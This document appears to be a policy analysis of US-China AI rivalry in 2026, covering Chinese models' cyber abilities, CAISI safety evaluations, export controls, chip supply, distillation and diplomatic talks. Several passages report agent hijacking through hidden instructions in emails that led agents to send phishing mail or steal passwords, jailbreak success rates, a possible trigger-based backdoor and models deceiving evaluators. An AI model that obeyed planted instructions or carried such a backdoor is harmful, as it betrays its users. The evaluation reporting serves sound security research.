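Release dates understate the American lead, because companies use new models internally before they sell them. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, its strongest model for cyberattacks in spring 2026, from general release.

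The gap in cyber ability has probably narrowed since the summer. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Another test used 41 flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. The simulated network had no active defenders, so K3's single success does not show that it could break into a well-protected company.

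*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that no publicly evaluated model could solve anything on one of Irregular's tests of long attacks at the end of 2025. Closed models did so in early 2026 and K3 in July, which suggested to Irregular that the gap on such tasks may be shrinking. In September, an American developer reported that Z.AI's newest open model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous to release. The House committees that cite this claim do not name the developer in their foreword. The developer has an interest in describing Chinese models as dangerous, but a five-month lag is within AISI's range.

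### Security, censorship and cost

CAISI published its first evaluation of Chinese models in September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when the tester used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while doing a task for a user. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow these instructions, and in the simulation some sent phishing emails or stole passwords.

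GLM-5.2 did much better less than a year later. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks against it and none succeeded, although attacks that CAISI's software tailored to the model sometimes did. The model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused when CAISI simply gave it the job of building exploits. It also answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did. Chinese models are therefore not inherently insecure, and a regulator would have to test each release.

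The comparison somewhat favours the American models, because CAISI tested them with their companies' external filters but tested GLM-5.2 from its downloaded weights, without any filters Z.AI may use on its own service. The test is fair for a business that plans to host GLM-5.2 itself, but less so for judging Z.AI, since such filters made a large difference to DeepSeek's R1.

CAISI measured censorship by how often a model's answers matched Chinese Communist Party positions. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the rate was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and minimal in Spanish and Arabic, so American users would notice less censorship than Chinese users. They can also remove the censorship with further training, as the American search company Perplexity did with R1 in February 2025 before publishing the result.

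In 2025, CAISI found that an American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best and cost 35% less to use. But in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the 2025 results showed that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, an American developer of open models, replied that NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, had turned open science into a security scare and had found no backdoors or hidden code. He was right that the evaluation showed weak safeguards and not sabotage, but a business whose agent leaks passwords is harmed whichever is the cause.

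### Misuse by attackers

The security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2026 that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The House committees describe break-ins around the same time at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions. The attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. Attackers like open-weight models because they can run them privately, without a provider monitoring their use.

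Defenders of open models ask how much harm these models add beyond what attackers could already do with closed models and ordinary hacking tools. An agency of the US Commerce Department applied this test of "marginal risk" in July 2024 and found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights. That conclusion is now out of date for cyberattacks, given what K3 and its successors can do. But the October reports do not show that the attacks would have failed without DeepSeek, so the size of the added risk is uncertain.

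Restricting American users would do little to prevent misuse, because hackers in other countries could still download the files and criminals in the United States would ignore the ban. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at certain points. The obvious one is before publication, but the developer and the Chinese government decide whether to publish a Chinese model. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a different defence in November, saying that American laboratories needed to stay ahead to protect against "dangerous" Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

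Openness also helps the people who study these risks. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers because it had the weights, and Arditi and colleagues needed access to their models' activations to examine refusals. Outsiders cannot inspect Claude or GPT this way unless the companies give them special access.

### Dependence and hidden influence

The House committees compare Chinese models to the telecommunications equipment of Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think models may be harder to remove, because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The company behind the programming tool Cursor, for instance, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi.

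Unlike Huawei's equipment, published weights cannot be switched off by the supplier, so a business can keep using the version it has while it looks for a replacement. But if a company designs its products around Qwen and Alibaba stops publishing new versions, the company must pay for access, move to another model or fall behind. Beijing could also threaten to withhold new models during a trade dispute. ChinaTalk notes that China's catalogue of controlled technologies has in recent years served as a list of such dependencies, mainly in rare earths, magnets and battery materials.

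Much of the case against restricting open-weight models rests on competition. Cheap open models let start-ups build products they could not otherwise afford, and they put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to lower their prices. If the US government removed the Chinese models, some of these start-ups would turn to American open models such as Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Reflection AI's Beam, but the House committees themselves find that these do not yet offer the price and performance the market demands.

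Running a Chinese model on American servers prevents its developer from collecting the user's data, but the model may still behave differently on certain subjects. CrowdStrike found in 2025 that R1 normally wrote insecure code in 19% of cases, but in about 27% when the prompt said the program was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental side effect of political training. A deliberate backdoor could be rarer and much harder to find, because the tester would have to guess what triggers it. No one has publicly demonstrated one in a major Chinese model.

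Just Security proposes that the US government and American developers write standards for jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and political bias, and apply them to every model regardless of origin. It believes no Chinese model would come close to passing. GLM-5.2's hijacking results make that less certain, and some American open models might fail as well. NIST can publish such standards but cannot make them binding.

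### What Washington has done, and what a ban would need

The existing restrictions apply mostly to government users. Texas, New York and Virginia barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025. The defence law Trump signed that December required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Civilian agencies have been less consistent. Reuters reported in September 2026 that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

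The administration has preferred to discourage private companies from using Chinese models. In July officials were considering procurement limits, regulatory pressure and cybersecurity warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). By November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, welcomed the idea. Disclosure would help customers and investigators find out where the models are running, but it would not make the models safer.

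The administration also supports American alternatives. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 endorsed open-weight models, and in August the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the Allen Institute for AI $152 million to build open models for science.

An Entity List designation would not stop downloads, so a ban would need another legal basis. A 2019 executive order gives the Commerce Department a more suitable power, which is to prohibit transactions in information technology from "foreign adversaries" if the transactions pose an unacceptable risk. Commerce used this power in 2024 to ban sales of antivirus software by the Russian company Kaspersky. But the order is based on an emergency-powers law that exempts informational materials, and federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok.

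Congress could pass a separate law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, largely because TikTok's Chinese owner could collect data on 170 million Americans. The government could not make the same argument about a model that an American company runs on its own servers. Opponents would also cite *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. No court appears to have decided whether that protection extends to weights, which are billions of numbers that no human can read as a message.

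A ban on Chinese models would be easiest to enforce against cloud companies and marketplaces such as OpenRouter. It would probably remove the models from most large American businesses, but private copies would survive.

### Beijing's support for openness, and its limits

In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Many observers took this as a commitment to keep publishing open-weight models, but Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi then turned to risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable. Chinese leaders have long insisted on pursuing development and security together, and Webster thinks they have not yet decided how to balance the two for open models.

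China's binding rules on generative AI may not cover developers who only publish model weights, because the rules apply to companies that provide a service to the public in mainland China. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, non-binding guidance from a national standards committee, lists dangers such as models deceiving their evaluators or escaping test environments, and recommends that developers check safety during training.

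The Ministry of Commerce moved towards firmer control on 16 October 2026, when it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. It would ban exports of certain AI tools for attacking critical infrastructure, defence or government systems. Developers would also need a licence to export the weights of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ calculations
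- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities or other measures, such as usage

The first threshold matches the one in the AI Diffusion Rule, whose control on weights the US has since abandoned. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model had reached it by 20 October, and that the largest training runs used about a fifth as much. Many Chinese models use only a small part of their network for each token, which keeps the number of calculations low. For example, the name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. Training takes roughly six calculations per active parameter for each token, so Alibaba would need this much text to reach the threshold:

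10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 billion) ≈ 175 trillion tokens

That is about five times the roughly 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported using to pretrain Qwen3 in 2025. The size threshold matters more for now, and four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, already exceed it.

The draft exempts technology that is already public, so existing open models can stay online. It is less clear how a developer could publish a new model above the thresholds. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) says an "automatic authorization" may be available for open-source releases. The ministry would leave apps and API access unrestricted, but a company that installs a restricted model on servers abroad would need a licence. A developer could therefore sell foreigners access to a model more freely than it could give them the model itself, even though open release has made Chinese models popular.

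The ministry says the revision is routine and does not target any country. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, defends it as a way to stop other countries from "cherry-picking" Chinese technology while they restrict China's research. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the draft as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow of models, though it has not chosen to.

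The licensing rules were still proposals on 3 December, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026). But a requirement to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) gives licensing a model's weights abroad as an example of what companies must register. The registration form also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-source releases.

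Some developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba introduced its newest Qwen flagship without publishing the weights, though Alibaba may also want to earn more from its best model. Z.AI's next flagship, GLM-5.5, could be an early test of the new policy. At roughly 3 trillion parameters, it would exceed the size threshold, and The Business Times reports that its release may slip into 2027, by which time the licensing rules could be in force.

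## What the restrictions have changed in China, and how the three issues affect one another

If Beijing does not let Z.AI publish GLM-5.5, the company itself will have to find the chips to run it for foreign customers. That would be hard, because Chinese companies have far less computing power than American ones and cannot easily buy or build more.

### How much computing power China has

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and production data, 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself.

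Another estimate from Epoch AI puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That share had fallen over time, but it excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) by then, roughly a third of China's total computing power from AI chips. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Including smuggled chips would raise China's share to about 7.5%, but this figure is rough because the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

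If 660,000 is a third, China had about 2 million H100e in all. Figures from Chinese media point to a similar amount. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, reports that the region of Inner Mongolia has 277 EFLOPS of AI computing power (an EFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second), or about 17% of the national total:

277 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 1,630 EFLOPS

That is about 1.6 million H100s if the figure counts 16-bit operations, and half as many if it counts 8-bit ones. Neither total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

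China is adding computing capacity quickly, but from a low base. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which is based partly on satellite images, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, grew from 19,000 H100e in March 2026 to 81,000 in August. The data centre still has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

### What limits Huawei

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Because each is fairly weak, they add up to about 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million for Nvidia:

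880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8%

The Institute for Progress, a US think tank that supports chip controls, puts Huawei's output even lower, at 1% to 2% of American production, according to the Hudson Institute.

Memory is the tightest constraint. Epoch divides Huawei's 2026 production by the memory each chip uses:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
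| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of these chips therefore depend on foreign memory. Chinese companies built up most of the stockpile before the US restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects it to run out in 2026. The 950PR avoids this problem and is good at processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, but it is less suited to generating the answer, which depends more on memory speed.

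CXMT, China's largest memory manufacturer, is expanding production of high-bandwidth memory. But Epoch estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese suppliers alone, it would make only about 1 million H100e in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output. Under very optimistic assumptions, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. These forecasts assume that both companies roughly keep to their plans, which chipmakers often fail to do.

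Huawei also depends on SMIC, China's leading chip factory, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines (these print the circuits onto silicon). SMIC's best process in mass production fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the one Nvidia is using for its newest chips. Huawei can make up for this with larger pieces of silicon, called dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the share of dies that work is:

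yield = e^(−D × A)

Here D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. At an illustrative 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of 665-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 45% of 400-square-millimetre dies. Huawei shrank the two dies in its main chip by about that much between the 910C and the 950, and Epoch thinks yield was the likely reason.

Die supply seems less of a problem than memory supply. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expects SMIC's capacity for advanced chips to rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027, and thinks this could support a large domestic market. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) describes lithography equipment as a serious bottleneck too.

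Huawei's chips also deliver less in practice than their specifications suggest, because its software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, and went back to Nvidia.

DeepSeek still wants to use Huawei chips. Bloomberg reported that it plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026). Each has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they would provide roughly as much as Horinger has now. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* adds that the site could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, and that DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan.

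### Why Chinese companies have bought so few H200s

Nvidia's H200 chips could relieve this shortage much sooner, but sales to China have been tiny. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank that wants the controls kept, says three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared around 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had received any. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

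Chinese officials were holding up imports of Nvidia's H200 chips. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* describes reports that they had told developers to run their models on Chinese chips, while considering H200s for advanced research. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August under import licences that Beijing grants case by case. James (2026) writes in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. In practice this meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

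In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that there had been a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's efforts to develop its own chips, The Straits Times reported. His explanation fits the Chinese government's policy better than it fits what Chinese developers want. Moonshot, for example, had agreed to pay $150 million to rent Nvidia B300s in Indonesia, with about half paid in advance instead of the typical 15% or so, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026).

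The B300 is also much faster than the H200, so a developer that could rent B300s abroad had less reason to press Beijing for permission to import H200s. Now that BIS requires licences for large rentals, interest in the H200 may grow, though Chinese officials would still have to approve the imports.

### Whether the controls slow China or strengthen Huawei

Supporters of the controls expect them to keep China's share of computing power small, so that its developers train fewer large models and struggle to serve their users. Nvidia has long argued that the controls instead drive Chinese customers to Huawei, and that their business helps Huawei improve its chips and software. According to The Next Web, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang has called the shift to Huawei a "horrible outcome" for America.

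Chinese customers have certainly moved towards domestic chips. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, expects domestic products to take nearly 90% of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026 and says that China has sped up its efforts at self-sufficiency despite the restrictions. But that market has too few chips, so Huawei can dominate it and still leave its customers short, which is roughly what Epoch's production estimates suggest. The Institute for Progress predicted in 2025 that Beijing would create demand for Huawei's chips whatever the US sold, and the H200 episode supports that prediction. Nvidia could reply that Beijing was able to turn the H200 away only because three years of controls had already built up Huawei's business.

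Hindustan Times' *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an opinion article from August 2025, cites Z.AI's GLM-4.5 model as proof that the controls had failed, because it matched Western competitors while running on only eight Nvidia H20s. Those chips were American, and eight are enough to run one copy of the model, but not to train it or serve millions of users. The same month, a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese companies had largely overcome the US restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, but this seems inconsistent with DeepSeek's failed training run.

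The argument that the controls backfire is stronger against some controls than others. Restricting Nvidia's sales increases demand for Huawei's chips, but restricting lithography machines and memory limits how many chips Huawei can supply. Selling more Nvidia chips to China would not remove that limit.

Epoch thinks Chinese developers could help Huawei improve its software over time by running demanding jobs on its chips and reporting what goes wrong, as American developers did for Nvidia. That process has barely begun. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* set out to check. If independent researchers confirmed several such runs, the case for Nvidia's view would be much stronger.

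So far the controls have probably denied China more computing power than they have prompted it to build. They have done less to hold back its models. The US has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022, yet most estimates put the best Chinese models only four to eight months behind. Rented and smuggled chips and efficient engineering partly explain why the gap is so small. Distillation and open weights have also helped Chinese developers manage with fewer chips.

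### Borrowed answers save chips

Suppose a developer would need 1,000 chips for a month to produce and check its own reasoning examples. That is a fifth of the capacity of a company with 5,000 chips, but only 0.2% for a company with 500,000. If both could get equally good examples from Claude instead, the smaller company would gain far more, because it would free a fifth of its chips for pretraining or serving customers. The chip controls therefore make American models' answers more valuable to Chinese developers and give them more reason to evade the rules against distillation.

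Distillation reduces the need for chips mainly in post-training. A developer still needs chips to pretrain a good base model, which learns more from another model's answers than a weak one does. More chips would therefore reduce a developer's need for those answers, but would also let it learn more from them. For a company that is very short of chips, the first effect is probably larger.

If distillation becomes harder, a developer can do more of the work on its own chips or distil a different model. Moonshot started distilling models from Google and Meta as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to access, according to a Russian account of Reuters' reporting, *США могут вдвое замедлить выпуск китайских ИИ-моделей, по данным Reuters* (2026). The claim comes from a single unnamed source. If it is right, stricter checks at two companies move some of the distillation to other companies' models,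 and those companies would have to adopt similar checks to stop it.

### Open weights bring in other people's chips

Users notice a shortage of chips most just after a popular release. In July 2025 Moonshot apologised for the speed of its Kimi K2 model with the words "Kimi K2 is SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW". Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes the shortage as one reason why Chinese developers publish their weights, since outside companies can then serve users when the developer cannot.

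The same thing happened a year later on a larger scale. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions within 48 hours of releasing Kimi K3 because it did not have enough chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Moonshot relied heavily on Nvidia's H20s to run the model. Beijing was discouraging companies from using those chips, but buyers of large Chinese servers faced waits of up to six months.

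Moonshot recommends connecting at least 64 chips to run K3, which is too many for most businesses but manageable for a cloud company. An American cloud company can run K3 for American customers on Nvidia chips that Moonshot cannot buy. This gets around part of the chip shortage without breaking any export rule, but it does not help Moonshot train its next model.

Publishing the weights also spreads whatever the developer gained by distillation, so one developer's fake accounts can benefit its competitors. When Anthropic shuts such accounts down, developers that never used Claude may lose that benefit too.

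Moonshot's K3 model involves all three disputes. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged in July that Moonshot had trained its models on restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand and distilled Anthropic's models on a large scale to develop K3. Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation. It then published the weights, so even if US officials could prove both allegations, they could not withdraw the model from circulation.

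### Two flagship models running late

Reuters reported in late November 2026 that Z.AI and Moonshot were having trouble with their next flagship models. It cited unnamed people familiar with the companies, and some of the most important claims come from only one of them.

Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but delayed it. One source cited by The Business Times said safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay. The company then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but the source said the new remote-access rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week, so it can hardly explain the earlier delay.

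Moonshot's main difficulty is with chips. It normally leaves about six months between major releases, and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K4 would then arrive around the middle of 2027. One of the sources said Chinese data centres cannot make up the shortfall. Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the rule applies there too. It also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

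The company has already dropped its $150 million Indonesian deal, whose size can be roughly estimated. Renting a B300 cost about $7.72 an hour at the end of October, according to an index that The Business Times cites:

$150 million ÷ $7.72 ≈ 19.4 million chip-hours

This would pay for about 2,200 chips for a year, or more if Moonshot had negotiated a lower price. Even 2,200 is several times the number a data centre may now provide to Chinese companies without a licence. By late November the hourly price had fallen by 7%, perhaps because Chinese customers were leaving the market.

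These two cases only partly fit Kyle Chan's expectation that measures against distillation would affect intermediate releases first, while limits on remote access would affect flagships. Moonshot released an intermediate model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, according to Exame's *Chinesa Moonshot AI cancela acordo de US$ 150 milhões para acessar chips* (2026). Z.AI released another, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, but the safeguards reportedly delayed its flagship. This makes sense if developers also use answers from other models in post-training their flagships. Chan may still be right about the timing, since the safeguards affected Z.AI before the new chip rule did.

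GLM-5.4 is another example of how developers adapt. Z.AI built it on an existing model with 750 billion parameters and says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If independent tests support the company's claim, Z.AI may be able to put off part of the computing that a larger model would require.

The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to the performance of leading Western developers. He thinks much depends on how much computing developers can get from the Nvidia chips they already have and on whether large Huawei systems run reliably. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term. But he thinks the move to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time, and that those who moved early will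 have an advantage.

### How one concession changes the others

Because the three issues are connected, neither government can judge the value of a concession on one of them in isolation. If the US allowed Chinese developers to rent more chips, they would have less need for American models' answers, so they would give up less by promising to stop unauthorised distillation. They would also depend less on foreign companies to run their models. But any developers that kept distilling would gain more from it, because their base models would be stronger.

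If Beijing acted against distillation first, Chinese developers would have to do more post-training on their own chips. The existing chip controls would then hurt them more, even if BIS left the rules unchanged, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for chips in return. If Beijing restricted the publication of weights, foreign cloud companies could no longer run the newest Chinese models on their own initiative. The developers would need computing power abroad to keep their foreign customers, so remote access to it would matter more to them.

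The Carnegie Endowment (2026), writing before the November rule, suggested that the US might have left remote access open partly to keep leverage for later. BIS has now used some of that leverage, but it can still trade individual licences. These licences will lose value if Chinese chips become good enough for training, so American negotiators have some reason to make a deal early. Epoch's forecasts suggest that the licences will lose value slowly.

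The US and China can value the same concession very differently. Washington saw permission to sell the H200 as a major concession, but Beijing has let in only a small number of the chips. Advanced memory would probably be worth more to Beijing, because Huawei could use it to make more of its own chips, and for the same reason it would be a much larger concession for the US.

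## What the two governments have negotiated so far

American and Chinese diplomats discussed the dangers of AI in 2024. In 2025, trade negotiators exchanged concessions on chip technology and minerals, apparently without discussing those dangers. Since September 2026, the trade negotiators have handled both subjects.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The delegations were led by Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department for the United States, and Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's North America department, for China. The Americans wanted to discuss the safety of advanced models and the misuse of AI, including by China. They had announced beforehand that their controls on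 technology exports were not open to negotiation.

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. The Chinese government's summary partly supports this account, because it stressed China's objection to American restrictions. The American summary focused on safety and misuse.

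Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought loss of control seemed abstract to them because Chinese companies were focused on practical uses of AI. Daniel Remler, who took part in the talks for the State Department, doubts that China was so uninterested. He says Chinese developers follow American work closely and admit that a shortage of computing power is holding them back. If he is right, the delegation's indifference in Geneva may have been partly a bargaining position.

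The two governments held no second round of talks before Biden left office, but Biden and Xi reached one agreement, in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to both governments' summaries of that meeting, the presidents affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, but the wording is narrower and does not cover, for example, software that warns of an incoming attack or recommends targets.

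The Lima statement has no provision for checking compliance, and it probably required neither government to give up much. The US had already made the same commitment publicly with Britain and France in 2022. Still, it is the clearest commitment on AI the two countries have made, and they reached it without any change to the chip controls. Sullivan says that he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks, but that they did not seem particularly interested.

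### Chips and rare earths, 2025

Chip rules became part of the trade negotiations during the tariff war of 2025. President Trump announced steep tariffs on 2 April. Two days later China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment, and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. Later in April the US halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

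Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in Geneva in May. They agreed to cut tariffs for 90 days, and China promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff countermeasures it had taken since 2 April. American officials soon complained that rare-earth licences were arriving too slowly, while Chinese officials objected to a new BIS warning that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law. At the end of May the US restricted exports to China of chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics.

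Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces export controls, joined the next round in London in June. China agreed to approve rare-earth exports that met its conditions, and the US lifted the May restrictions in early July. Both governments described this as an exchange. Lutnick said the US had imposed its measures because rare earths were not arriving, and would remove them as deliveries resumed.

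Officials have given conflicting accounts of whether the H20 was part of the trade negotiations. In June Bessent told Congress that there was no exchange of AI chips for rare earths. A month later the administration allowed H20 sales again, and Lutnick said it had put the chip in the trade deal "with the magnets". Bessent then called the H20 a "negotiating chip" that the US had used in Geneva and London. China's Ministry of Commerce said the US had approved the sales on its own initiative. The later American statements are more convincing than Bessent's denial because they match the order of events and come from two of the negotiators, but neither government has published a text that mentions the H20.

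The dispute escalated again in the autumn. On 29 September BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which affected thousands of subsidiaries. China responded on 9 October with much broader rare-earth rules. Foreign manufacturers would have needed a Chinese licence to export some products in which Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the value, and China would have reviewed exports used to make advanced chips case by case. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Bessent, Greer and He negotiated a truce in Kuala Lumpur, and Trump and Xi approved it in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October.

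| Meeting in 2025 | The US agreed to | China agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May | Cut its tariffs from 145% to 30% for 90 days | Cut its tariffs from 125% to 10% for 90 days and suspend other countermeasures |
| London, June | Lift restrictions on chip-design software, jet-engine parts and ethane | Approve rare-earth exports that met its conditions |
| Busan, October | Suspend the rule on subsidiaries for a year, halve its 20% fentanyl tariff and suspend port fees on Chinese ships | Suspend the October rare-earth rules for a year, end retaliation against American chip companies and buy soybeans |

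The US delayed the rule on subsidiaries until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. The two governments described China's commitments differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" its existing and proposed controls on rare earths. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce announced only that it would suspend the October measures for a year. Its licensing requirements from April remained in place, and American officials were still complaining about shortages in 2026.

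After meeting Xi in Busan, Trump said they had talked about chips but not about Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time. He said China would discuss purchases with Nvidia, and the US government would act as a kind of referee.

In London and Busan, the negotiators mostly agreed to undo measures their governments had recently imposed. The American chip controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in place after both rounds, as did the Chinese licensing system of April 2025. Reversing recent measures made agreement easier, but it also gave each government a reason to impose new restrictions before a meeting so that it had something to offer. Trump's decision in December to allow H200 sales went further, because BIS had restricted chips of that power since 2022. He said Xi had responded positively, but announced no Chinese concession in return.

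### Beijing, May 2026

The administration's interest in AI talks revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, its most capable model at cyberattacks. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm about Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Before Trump's visit to Beijing, a senior official said the White House wanted to "open up a conversation" but had not decided what form the channel should take. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, said then that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks on governing AI because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race.

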